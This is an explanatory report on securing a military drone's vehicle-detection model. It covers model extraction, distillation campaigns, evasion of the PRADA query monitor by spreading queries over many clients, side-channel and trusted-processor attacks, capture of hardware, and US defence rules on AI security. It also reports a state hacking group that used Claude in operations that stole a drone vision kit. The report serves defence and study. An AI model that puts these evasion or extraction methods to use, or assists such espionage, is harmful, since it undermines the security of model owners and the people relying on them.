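true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can find at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of the members, plus δ. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows:

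| ε | Most members an attacker can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate, before adding δ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 8 | no limit (the formula gives 298%) |

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If the drone photographed the same depot eight times, protecting each picture with ε = 1 protects the depot as a whole only with ε = 8, which is too weak to be useful at this false-positive rate. To protect a place, the contractor would have to treat all pictures of it as a single record.

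The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. For each picture, the program calculates the gradient and shortens it if it is longer than a set limit. It then sums the batch's gradients and adds random noise before updating the weights. Shortening stops one unusual picture from moving the weights very far, and the noise hides its remaining effect.

Limiting gradients and adding noise both make learning harder. Suppose the program limits each gradient to a length of 1 and adds noise of typical size 1 to each of 125,000 weights. The total length of the noise is about √125,000, or 354, while the gradients from a batch of 128 pictures can add up to a length of at most 128. A batch of 10,000 could contribute far more than the noise, but it takes much more computing. Accuracy probably falls most for rare vehicles, because they appear in few training pictures.

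Jebreel and Sánchez write that differential privacy inevitably makes models less useful and that this has limited its adoption. The loss depends on ε, the amount of data and the task, so the contractor would have to measure it on its own detector. In their tests, ordinary measures against overfitting cut leakage and changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Those measures are the obvious first step, although they do not guarantee protection against a better attack.

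Many developers accept a large ε because they assume that real attacks fall far short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe when the base model is untrusted. They planted a unit that responded to only one chosen picture and got close to the limit using queries alone. They specifically describe values above 8, which some deployed systems have used, as unsafe in this situation.

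The allied guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published by New Zealand's NCSC, recommends differential privacy, anonymised data or synthetic data where possible, but says these methods reduce the damage from extraction without preventing it. That seems too pessimistic about differential privacy with a small ε, which limits extraction of anything that appears in only one record. The guidance is right, however, that differential privacy does not prevent extraction of a fact repeated in hundreds of reports.

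### How to classify a model trained on secret data

These attacks make it hard to argue that a model trained on secret pictures is unclassified simply because nobody can read its weights. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) leaves differences in classification to existing policy and does not settle whether such a model is classified. It refers readers to Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classified information.

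Under that order, anyone who puts classified information into a new form must carry over its classification. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

The first rule suggests classifying the vehicle detector at the same level as the most secret pictures in its training set, unless someone can show that those pictures cannot be recovered. The compilation rule could apply even if every picture were unclassified. A detector trained on 40,000 harmless pictures may still show which vehicles the drone can recognise and which it tends to miss, information that no single picture reveals.

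If the detector is classified as secret, the unit may not be able to put it on a cheap drone that it expects to lose, or give it to an ally. The contractor could argue for a lower classification if it used a trusted base model, trained with a small ε and tested the result for leaks. Those measures would make a reasonable case that individual pictures are protected, but they would not hide the detector's capabilities. A model that recognises a secret vehicle reveals that its makers knew about the vehicle, however well they protected each photograph.

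The Pentagon guide also recommends that system owners review an AI system's output, at least each time they renew its authorisation, and decide whether the system needs a higher security category. These categories describe how much harm a breach would do and are separate from classification levels such as "secret". The reviewers would need to try the attacks described here, because memorised text may never appear in a model's everyday answers.

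### Secrets typed into an outside service

"Data leakage" can also mean that users disclose sensitive information to the company that runs a model. If an officer pastes a secret report into a commercial chatbot, the company receives it immediately, without any attack on the model. The text may stay in the company's logs even if no model ever trains on it, and training the chatbot with differential privacy would not protect those logs.

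The remedies also differ. The unit can block outside services on its computers, provide an approved one and train its staff. For approved suppliers, New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to find out which companies can see their data, how they use it and whether it goes abroad. If a supplier trains a later model on the officer's report, other customers might be able to use extraction attacks to recover parts of it.

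## Copying a model by queries, intrusion or capture

An enemy may want the detector itself more than the pictures used to train it. The enemy can steal the model's weights or build a copy through model extraction, which requires only queries and the model's answers.

### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this can take. Their easiest target was a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number b and converts the total into a probability:

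p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The attacker can undo the conversion by calculating the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation, and three answers are enough to find w₁, w₂ and b.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.018 | −4 | w₂ + b = −4 |

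The weights are therefore 2 and −3, and b is −1. The copy also matches the original on inputs the attacker never tried. At (1, 1) the log-odds are 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so both models output 0.119.

Copying a model with d inputs takes d + 1 of its answers. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices at the time, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The size of the training set does not affect this cost.

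The team also copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown numbers. The equations for these numbers can't be solved directly, so the researchers trained a second network until its probabilities matched those the original had returned. The copy agreed with the original on 97.2% of random inputs after 2,225 queries, and on 99.99% after 11,125. In all these tests the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, some hosted on commercial services.

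### Why large networks are harder to copy exactly

The best of those copies took five queries per weight. At that rate, copying a language model with 0.8 billion weights would take 4 billion queries, or more than a year at 100 queries a second. The real number could be much higher, because a larger network has more ways to match the collected answers and still differ from the original on other inputs.

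Some information about a model also cannot be recovered from its answers. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, so an attacker cannot learn the original order by querying it.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why methods that recover small networks almost exactly fail on commercial language models. Those methods change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, but a language model's input consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Language models also contain components that the methods can't handle, return outputs with limited precision and are far larger. The vehicle detector's input is an image, which can be changed slightly, but the detector's size and complexity would still be obstacles.

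### Recovering one layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues instead targeted the last layer. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to give one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In one version of Llama, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

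This restricts what the scores can be. For example, a model with a width of 1 and a vocabulary of three tokens might have the weights 1, 2 and −1 in its last layer. If the number entering the layer is 3, the scores are 3, 6 and −3. If it is 0.5, they are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. Every set of scores is a multiple of 1, 2 and −1, so an attacker can tell that the width is 1 and that the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −1. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are instead 2, 4 and −2, because those weights would give the same scores if the numbers entering the layer were half as large.

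For a model of width h, the attacker collects somewhat more than h sets of scores and calculates how many are independent. That number is the width. The same calculation gives the last layer's weights multiplied by an unknown h × h table, which corresponds to the unknown factor in the small example.

Commercial services didn't show users all the scores, but some let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the top few. The team combined these two features to work out the remaining scores.

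| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | found, but withheld | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths. To protect the model's weights, the team didn't carry out the $2,000 attack.

The result surprised people because it was the first time anyone had recovered precise information about the inside of a commercial language model of this kind. But the last layer is only a small part of a model. In a Llama with 7 billion weights, it holds about 131 million, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, and no immediate practical use for the one they had. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and reports that the model's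 answers can reveal a bottleneck there, which is a detail of the architecture and far short of a copy of the weights.

OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. One remedy is to stop users combining the two features, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Another is to mislead the attacker about the model's width. By adding small dummy weights and random noise, the researchers made a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

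### Imitation through outputs

An attacker can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights by collecting the model's answers and training a different network on them. Engineers call this distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

If the original (the teacher) gives probabilities, the copy (the student) can learn from all of them. For each input, training reduces

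loss = −Σ pᵢ · log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's. If the teacher says a picture is 70% likely to be a truck and 25% likely to be a bus, the student learns that the two look alike, which the label "truck" would not have taught it. If the teacher returns only text, the student trains on the text as if a person had written it.

This procedure does not make the student's weights resemble the teacher's. The student can have a different architecture and a tenth as many weights. It learns only the behaviour that the queries elicit from the teacher, so a copy of the vehicle detector made with ordinary photographs would probably lack any backdoor, as the student models in TrojAI did.

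### The accusations of 2026

The largest known claims of copying come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave a much higher figure for Alibaba and attributed new campaigns since February to seven Chinese labs.

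| Company accused | When Anthropic made the claim | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | September | over 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so it would be wrong to add them.

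According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Alibaba's system added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

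OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek and others were using disguised methods to "free-ride" on its investment, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports.

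None of the three companies accused in February had answered publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba, also accused, had not replied to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argued that distillation is a common technique, that Chinese companies had progressed by lawful means, and that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. The newspaper also pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it used for training.

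The accusations are detailed, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of its counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and used the June letter to ask Congress for penalties and tighter chip controls. Some of the Qwen models' ability may come from Claude, but the published figures count exchanges and don't measure how much the models improved as a result.

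The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, two days before the date of Anthropic's letter, and Alibaba sued to challenge the listing, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

### Queries spread over many clients

Services usually look for extraction attacks by monitoring each customer separately. Anthropic's reports suggest why this fails. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers.

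Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested both tricks in a laboratory in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*. Most of the team work for the German branch of Thales, a defence company, and they presented the paper at a military communications conference. Their target was a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. They protected it with PRADA, a well-known method that measures the distances between one client's queries and raises an alarm if those distances don't follow the bell curve expected of ordinary use. PRADA needs at least 50 queries from a client before it can apply this test.

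The attacker had 2,500 queries to spend. The team measured precision (the share of alarms that were correct), recall (the share of attack queries that set off an alarm) and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client sends everything | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients take turns | no correct alarms | 0% | 0% |
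| 400 clients, but PRADA pools all queries | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| The same, with 99% ordinary traffic mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With 400 clients, each sends six or seven queries, so PRADA never reaches the 50 it needs from any one client, and a stricter alarm threshold would not help. Pooling queries across clients solves that problem and improves on the single-client result.

In the last row, PRADA flagged nearly all of the attacker's queries even when they were mixed with ordinary traffic. But only one query in a hundred belonged to the attack, and only one alarm in a hundred was correct, the same rate as flagging every query. The alarms would therefore not help an analyst tell the attacker's queries from ordinary ones.

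To hide 2,500 queries in 99% ordinary traffic, though, an attacker has to send about 250,000 queries in total, or 625 per client. A limit on total volume might then catch an attack that statistical tests miss.

The experiment shows that monitoring each client separately doesn't work against an attacker with many identities. It is weaker evidence of how easily such an attacker could copy a military model, because the target model recognised handwritten digits, PRADA was the only defence tested, and the paper reports how often PRADA detected the attack, not how good the stolen copies were.

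### Rate limits, coarser answers and watermarks

A rate limit slows a single client, but an attacker can get around it by spreading queries across many clients. At 100 queries a day, one client needs 25 days to send 2,500, while 400 clients can send them in an afternoon. Banning accounts has the same weakness. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Rate limits make more sense on a military network, where each user has a verified identity and an enemy can't easily create 400 false ones.

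Another defence is to return less information in each answer. In the example with two inputs, rounding the probabilities to two decimals turns 0.018 into 0.02, and the attacker calculates the second weight as −2.90 instead of −3, a small error. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack on a model that returned only labels.

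A model that returns only a label, such as "truck", is much harder to copy. The attacker has to search for the points where the label changes. In the example, the label changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 0). By repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the interval, the attacker can place the change at x₁ = 0.5 to within 0.001, but this takes ten queries instead of one. The attacker can also learn only the ratios between the weights from labels. A model with weights 4 and −6 and b = −2 would give the same label as the example model at every point.

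Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that also used confidence scores. For small neural networks, about 108,000 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on 98.2% of random inputs. Hiding the confidence scores therefore slows copying but doesn't prevent it, and an operator who only needs to see a box around each truck loses little. This protection is no use to a company that sells a chatbot, because its customers pay for detailed answers.

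Watermarks help an owner prove afterwards that someone copied the model. The owner might train the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then try those inputs on a suspected copy. However, an attacker who never sends the secret inputs may not copy the odd answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the defences as fragmented, each with its own limits, and stresses how hard it is to protect a model without making it less useful.

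A watermark is less useful to an army than to a company, because a company can sue whoever copied its model, while an enemy will not hand over its copy for inspection. The contractor could still give each unit's detector a different mark, so that a leaked file shows which unit lost it. A mark based on secret inputs is technically a backdoor, so the contractor would have to record it, or a later check for tampering could raise a false alarm.

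### Intrusion and insiders

A thief who gets the model file has an exact copy, and none of the defences against queries apply. Anthropic's September report describes a case close to the vehicle detector, involving a hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. Using Claude throughout its operations, the group read the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit of a drone vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned its architecture, hardware parts, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic does not say whether the kit contained trained weights, but software of this kind may well include them.

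People with permission to use a model can also leak it. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, a watermarked copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

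Small models are easier to smuggle out. A language model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up about 1 terabyte, and sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 22 hours, long enough for somebody to notice. A detector with 20 million 8-bit weights takes up 20 megabytes, so it would take under two seconds to send over the same connection and would fit on any memory card. Limiting outgoing traffic is therefore a sensible precaution for large AI companies, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone stealing such a detector from a contractor.

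### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published by the American research institute RAND, ranks defences by the attacker they should be able to stop. The report focuses on the leading AI companies, but its scale is useful for any model.

| Level | Attacker | Example of the effort involved |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
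| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To reach the higher security levels, an organisation has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and ensure that programs can read them only through a small, closely monitored interface. The RAND team expected protection against the strongest attackers to require much more investment over the following years.

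A contractor that builds a detector for use against a state should aim for at least SL4, yet a small supplier may have trouble reaching SL3. Pentagon contracts impose their own security rules, but an enemy will look for the weakest of the companies that hold a copy. The levels also rest on the assumption that the owner controls the place where the model runs, which isn't true of a detector on a drone.

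### Side channels

A running computer leaks information through its timing, power use and radio emissions, and an attacker can measure these side channels without opening the model file. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

TPUXtract, a 2024 attack on Google's Edge TPU, is more relevant to drones because the chip is small and runs neural networks on portable devices. Researchers at North Carolina State University placed a probe close to the chip and recorded its electromagnetic signals while it ran a network. They compared the recordings with those of known layers, one layer at a time, and identified each layer's type and settings with 99.91% accuracy. The attack recovered the network's architecture but not its weights. An enemy could use the architecture to build a better student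 model, but the enemy would need the chip on a laboratory bench, and by then may have easier ways to read the weights.

### Captured equipment

When armed forces lose a drone, an enemy may recover the models stored on it. In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone, and it later showed aircraft that looked very similar. If a crashed drone stores the vehicle detector on an ordinary memory card, an enemy technician can copy the model in minutes.

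Encrypting the card makes the file useless without the key. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key must be on board during the flight. If the key is on the same card, encryption gives no protection. It is safer to load the key before take-off into memory that loses its contents without power. If the drone crashes and the battery fails, the key is then erased, though memory chips can hold their contents for seconds or minutes after power is lost, and longer if cooled. If the battery survives, the enemy may be able to recover the key from the running computer.

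This approach requires somebody to load the key before each flight, and a drone that restarts in the air can't run its detector. A separate security chip that stores the key permanently avoids both problems, but an enemy who captures the drone also captures the key, and the model's secrecy then depends on how well the chip resists attack.

### Protected processors and how researchers broke them

Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, and decrypt it only inside the chip. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way, and NVIDIA offers a similar mode on some graphics cards. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that a particular program is running inside the protected area. A contractor could require this attestation before sending its model's weights to a rented server.

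In 2025, three teams showed how to defeat these protections with cheap hardware:

- Battering RAM, by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. The board behaved normally while the computer started and later redirected memory accesses. It defeated protections in both SGX and SEV-SNP.
- WireTap, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the traffic between processor and memory with second-hand equipment and recovered the key that SGX uses to sign attestations.
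- TEE.fail extended this to DDR5, the newest of the common types of server memory, for under $1,000. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and showed that a forged attestation could also undermine NVIDIA's protected mode.

All three exploited the fact that these processors, to save time, encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. If a secret is either 0 or 1, and the attacker has already seen the encrypted form of each at that address, the attacker can recognise the secret the next time one of them appears, without breaking the encryption.

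Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover attackers with physical access to the hardware. That limit is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the main worry is an intruder or administrator working through software, but an enemy who captures a drone has physical access to its computer. The three attacks were on server memory, and a drone's computer may have a different design, so the results don't show that an enemy could break its protections. They are still a reason for a buyer to ask what "protected" covers before relying on it.

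### Military anti-tamper rules

Armed forces faced this problem long before they had machine-learning models, because missiles and radars also contain secrets. Pentagon Directive 5200.47E, first issued in 2015, requires programmes to consider anti-tamper measures, which is engineering that stops or slows an enemy trying to exploit captured or exported equipment. The measures protect "critical program information", the Pentagon's term for the parts of a system that give American forces their technical advantage. The definition mentions software algorithms, so a detector's weights could well qualify, but the rules make little difference unless the programme identifies the weights as critical.

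A typical anti-tamper design has sensors that detect when somebody opens the case, cuts a wire or lowers the temperature, and a circuit that then erases the keys. Manufacturers can also embed the electronics in resin that is hard to remove without destroying them. Much of the detail is classified, so outsiders can't judge how well these designs work.

Delaying an enemy's extraction of a model's weights can help the defender. If extraction takes nine months and the contractor releases a new detector every six months, the enemy will always be studying an old model. How much the delay helps depends on whether tricks that fool the old detector also fool the new one.

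### What an enemy can do with a copy

A copied detector may be of limited use to an enemy because it was trained to find the enemy's own vehicles, not those of the army that built it. The enemy could still use it against a third country with similar trucks, or save time and money by using it as a starting point for training its own detector. The enemy could also try to recover some of the training pictures from the copy.

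For most enemies, the copy would be more valuable for testing attacks. With the weights, they can calculate adversarial paint patterns directly, test thousands overnight and use only the best one in the field. The drone unit would see nothing unusual until the trucks disappeared from its screens. Schwarzer and colleagues give this use of a copied model as a main reason to protect military models, although they did not measure how well it works.

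An enemy who has only an imitation of the detector needs patterns that transfer, meaning that patterns designed to fool the imitation also fool the detector. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested transfer in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They queried models hosted by three companies, trained substitute models on the outputs and designed adversarial examples against the substitutes. The model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

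Those models read handwritten digits, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Liu, Chen and colleagues used larger image classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They found that patterns often transferred if the aim was only to cause an error, but rarely if the second model had to give one particular wrong answer. Patterns designed against several models at once transferred better. An enemy that needs the detector to report nothing may face a task closer to forcing a particular wrong answer, which is harder.

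A pattern painted on a real truck also has to work from different heights and angles, in shade and in rain. If a pattern hid the truck in 80% of video frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in ten frames in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The real chance is higher because successive frames look alike, but it is still harder for the enemy to hide a truck from a circling drone than a test on single photographs suggests.

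An enemy with the exact weights does not need a pattern that transfers between different models, only one that still works outdoors. Replacing the detector may not help much if the contractor fine-tunes each new version from the same public model, since models built this way tend to share weaknesses. Changing the base model from time to time would make a captured copy outdated sooner.

### The likeliest route to the vehicle detector

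Outsiders can hardly query the detector, because it runs on an aircraft and reports to its own operators. An enemy could park trucks in different paint and see which ones the drone's side attacks, but each trial yields at most one uncertain answer, since a commander may ignore a truck that the detector found. At ten trials a day, collecting 2,500 answers would take 250 days, and the enemy would probably lose many trucks. Queries would become a real threat only if the contractor put a version online for testing, or if an ally with a compromised network could use the model freely.

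Capture fits much better because the enemy needs only one drone that comes down in fair condition, and the army will fly many of them, probably over the enemy's best air defences. Intrusion at the contractor is the next best fit. It takes more skill, but it can yield the training pictures and every later version of the model. The theft of the drone vision kit shows that state hackers are already looking for this kind of material.

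The drone unit should therefore assume that an enemy will eventually have the detector's weights. Encrypting the weights with keys that are erased when power is lost and adding anti-tamper electronics can delay this, and both cost little compared with an aircraft. The unit should also test the detector against attackers who have full access to the weights. Analysts should compare the detector's results with radar or infrared images, because a painted pattern designed to fool an ordinary camera is less likely to work on those.

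## United States law and Pentagon rules on AI security

Most of the defences that would protect the vehicle detector take time or money, so the contractor will probably adopt them only if its contract requires them. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for its own use of AI and for its suppliers, but let it decide most of their content.

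### What Section 1512 requires

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to "develop and implement" an AI security policy for the whole department. According to the text in AGORA, the policy must address five things:

1. Protection against threats specific to AI, including the seven that the law names.
2. Security measures throughout a system's life.
3. The use of frameworks that industry already recognises.
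4. Standards for governing, testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, to protect them from corruption and unauthorised changes.
5. Training that prepares staff to find and fix weaknesses specific to AI.

These are topics rather than standards, so the Pentagon could arguably comply on serialisation attacks by banning pickle files, requiring a scanner or telling programmes to be careful. Of these, only the ban would do much to protect the contractor's training machine.

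There is a case for leaving the details out of the law. PyTorch's weights-only mode was considered safe until a researcher bypassed it, so a law that required that mode by name would have gone out of date. But such an open list will make it hard for Congress to tell whether the Pentagon has done what Congress wanted.

The Secretary also had to review how well the department's current practices work and report to the two Armed Services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to identify gaps, assess commercial tools that protect AI systems while they run, and set out what further money or legal powers the Pentagon needs. It had to cover AI software that staff use without authorisation. Such use bypasses the rules for approved software, for example when an officer pastes a secret report into an unapproved chatbot.

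The order of the deadlines is odd. The policy was due 76 days before the report on the gaps it was supposed to close.

### Whether the Pentagon met the deadlines

Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public. In July 2026, after the policy deadline, the public library of the Department of War's chief information officer listed a 2025 guide to AI security but no policy under Section 1512.

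The Pentagon may still have met both deadlines. Section 1512 does not require it to publish the policy, and the library keeps some memos behind a staff login. The report goes to Congress, and the Pentagon has good reason to keep a list of its weaknesses secret. But the contractor can't follow a policy it hasn't seen. If one exists only inside the Pentagon, the contractor will learn of it through the terms of its next contract.

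### Section 1513: rules for contractors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The Secretary must then make these contractors follow it by amending the Pentagon's contracting regulations or by similar means.

The framework must deal with threats including insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. It covers the technology as the law defines it, which includes source code, weights, training data, development methods and the software that evaluates whether the system is trustworthy. For the vehicle detector, this would include the 40,000 drone pictures and the program that runs the acceptance tests. It makes sense to include the test program, because an intruder who altered it could make a backdoored detector pass.

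The definition of a covered company is narrower, since it requires an agreement with the Pentagon. Subcontractor B, which labels the drone pictures, has an agreement only with the contractor, so Section 1513 may not apply to it unless the new rules make contractors pass their duties on to subcontractors. ExampleLab, which published the base model, has no agreement with the Pentagon or the contractor. An attacker could poison the detector through either Subcontractor B or ExampleLab.

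The framework has to be risk-based, with security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The strictest requirements are meant for "the most highly capable" AI systems that attackers are likely to want. They should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and commanding forces.

It isn't clear whether the vehicle detector would belong in this top tier. "Highly capable" suggests a large language model, and the detector can do very little by comparison. But an enemy army might want the detector more than any chatbot. The law ties the priorities to risk assessments and threat reports, so the Pentagon could include the detector.

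Section 1513 also requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits of each set of requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Signing each release of the detector takes minutes, so delay is a weak reason not to require it. A second team labelling all 40,000 pictures at 30 seconds each, however, would need about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. The Secretary would have to judge whether the chance of catching a poisoned label justifies that time.

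The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI* (2026) that the framework has no deadline. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the Secretary's progress update to Congress was due. A Washington Examiner commentary, *Binders won't stop bullets*, discussed the law in July, after that date, but the update goes to congressional committees and the Pentagon does not have to publish it.

Binding rules on AI security could take years. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking contractors' security, began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, contractors would not have to follow it until about 2031.

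The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts, data poisoning and the duty to build on existing security frameworks under Section 1512, but in the statute they are all in Section 1513. A contractor who relies on the summary could wrongly conclude that these are matters for the Pentagon's internal policy and not for the contractor's own contracts.

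### Training, NSA guidance and incident reports

Section 1515 requires the Pentagon to add AI to its mandatory cybersecurity training for members of the armed forces and civilian employees by 18 December 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*, 2025). This group includes the technician who carries the detector's file to the aircraft.

In November 2026 Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official responsible for the cyber workforce, announced that all cybersecurity roles would have AI as "a fundamental requirement in training" (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). The requirement covers a workforce of about 240,000, which Gorak said was 24,000 people short. This training alone would not satisfy Section 1515, because most people who handle models or use chatbots are not cybersecurity staff.

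According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the National Security Agency (NSA) must write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's own systems. It must identify the parts of the supply chain that would most help a hostile state that gained access to them. The section sets no deadline.

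This guidance could be especially useful to small contractors, which know far less than the NSA about how state hackers work. The agency may publish it in classified or unclassified form and share it with companies as it sees fit. If the useful parts are classified, ExampleLab and other publishers of open models probably won't be able to read them.

A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee for the fiscal 2027 act proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Without such a programme, the drone unit might never hear that another unit had found a backdoor in a detector built from the same base model.

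### The Pentagon's tailoring guide

Until the Pentagon publishes a policy under Section 1512, its most useful public document on AI security is probably the July 2025 tailoring guide, which explains how to apply the department's ordinary security process to AI.

In that process, an official must authorise a system before anyone can use it. The guide divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is the hardware and software that host it. Only the infrastructure needs authorisation, but its file must include the results of a security assessment of the model. For the detector, the official would consider the aircraft's computer together with evidence about where the model came from, how the contractor trained it and what the scans and tests found.

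The guide's tables cover four phases of a system's life: design, development, use and monitoring. For each phase, one table lists threats and another lists controls, which are standard security measures with code numbers. Most of the threats come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Each controls table shows whether a measure applies to the model, the infrastructure or both.

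In the design phase, for example, the threat is that an attacker has compromised the hardware, data, software or model before the Pentagon acquires it. The controls include recording where a component came from (provenance, SR-4) and checking that it is genuine and unaltered. To comply, the contractor could record which revision of ExampleLab's model it downloaded and compare the file's hash with one from the publisher.

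During development, the threats include attackers adding poisoned data, changing labels or altering the training process. The controls include integrity checks (SI-7), which should reveal unauthorised changes to software or data.

The table for the development phase lists about 200 controls and doesn't match each one to a particular attack. A small contractor could therefore spend months on login rules and privacy notices before it reached the check that would detect a replaced model file.

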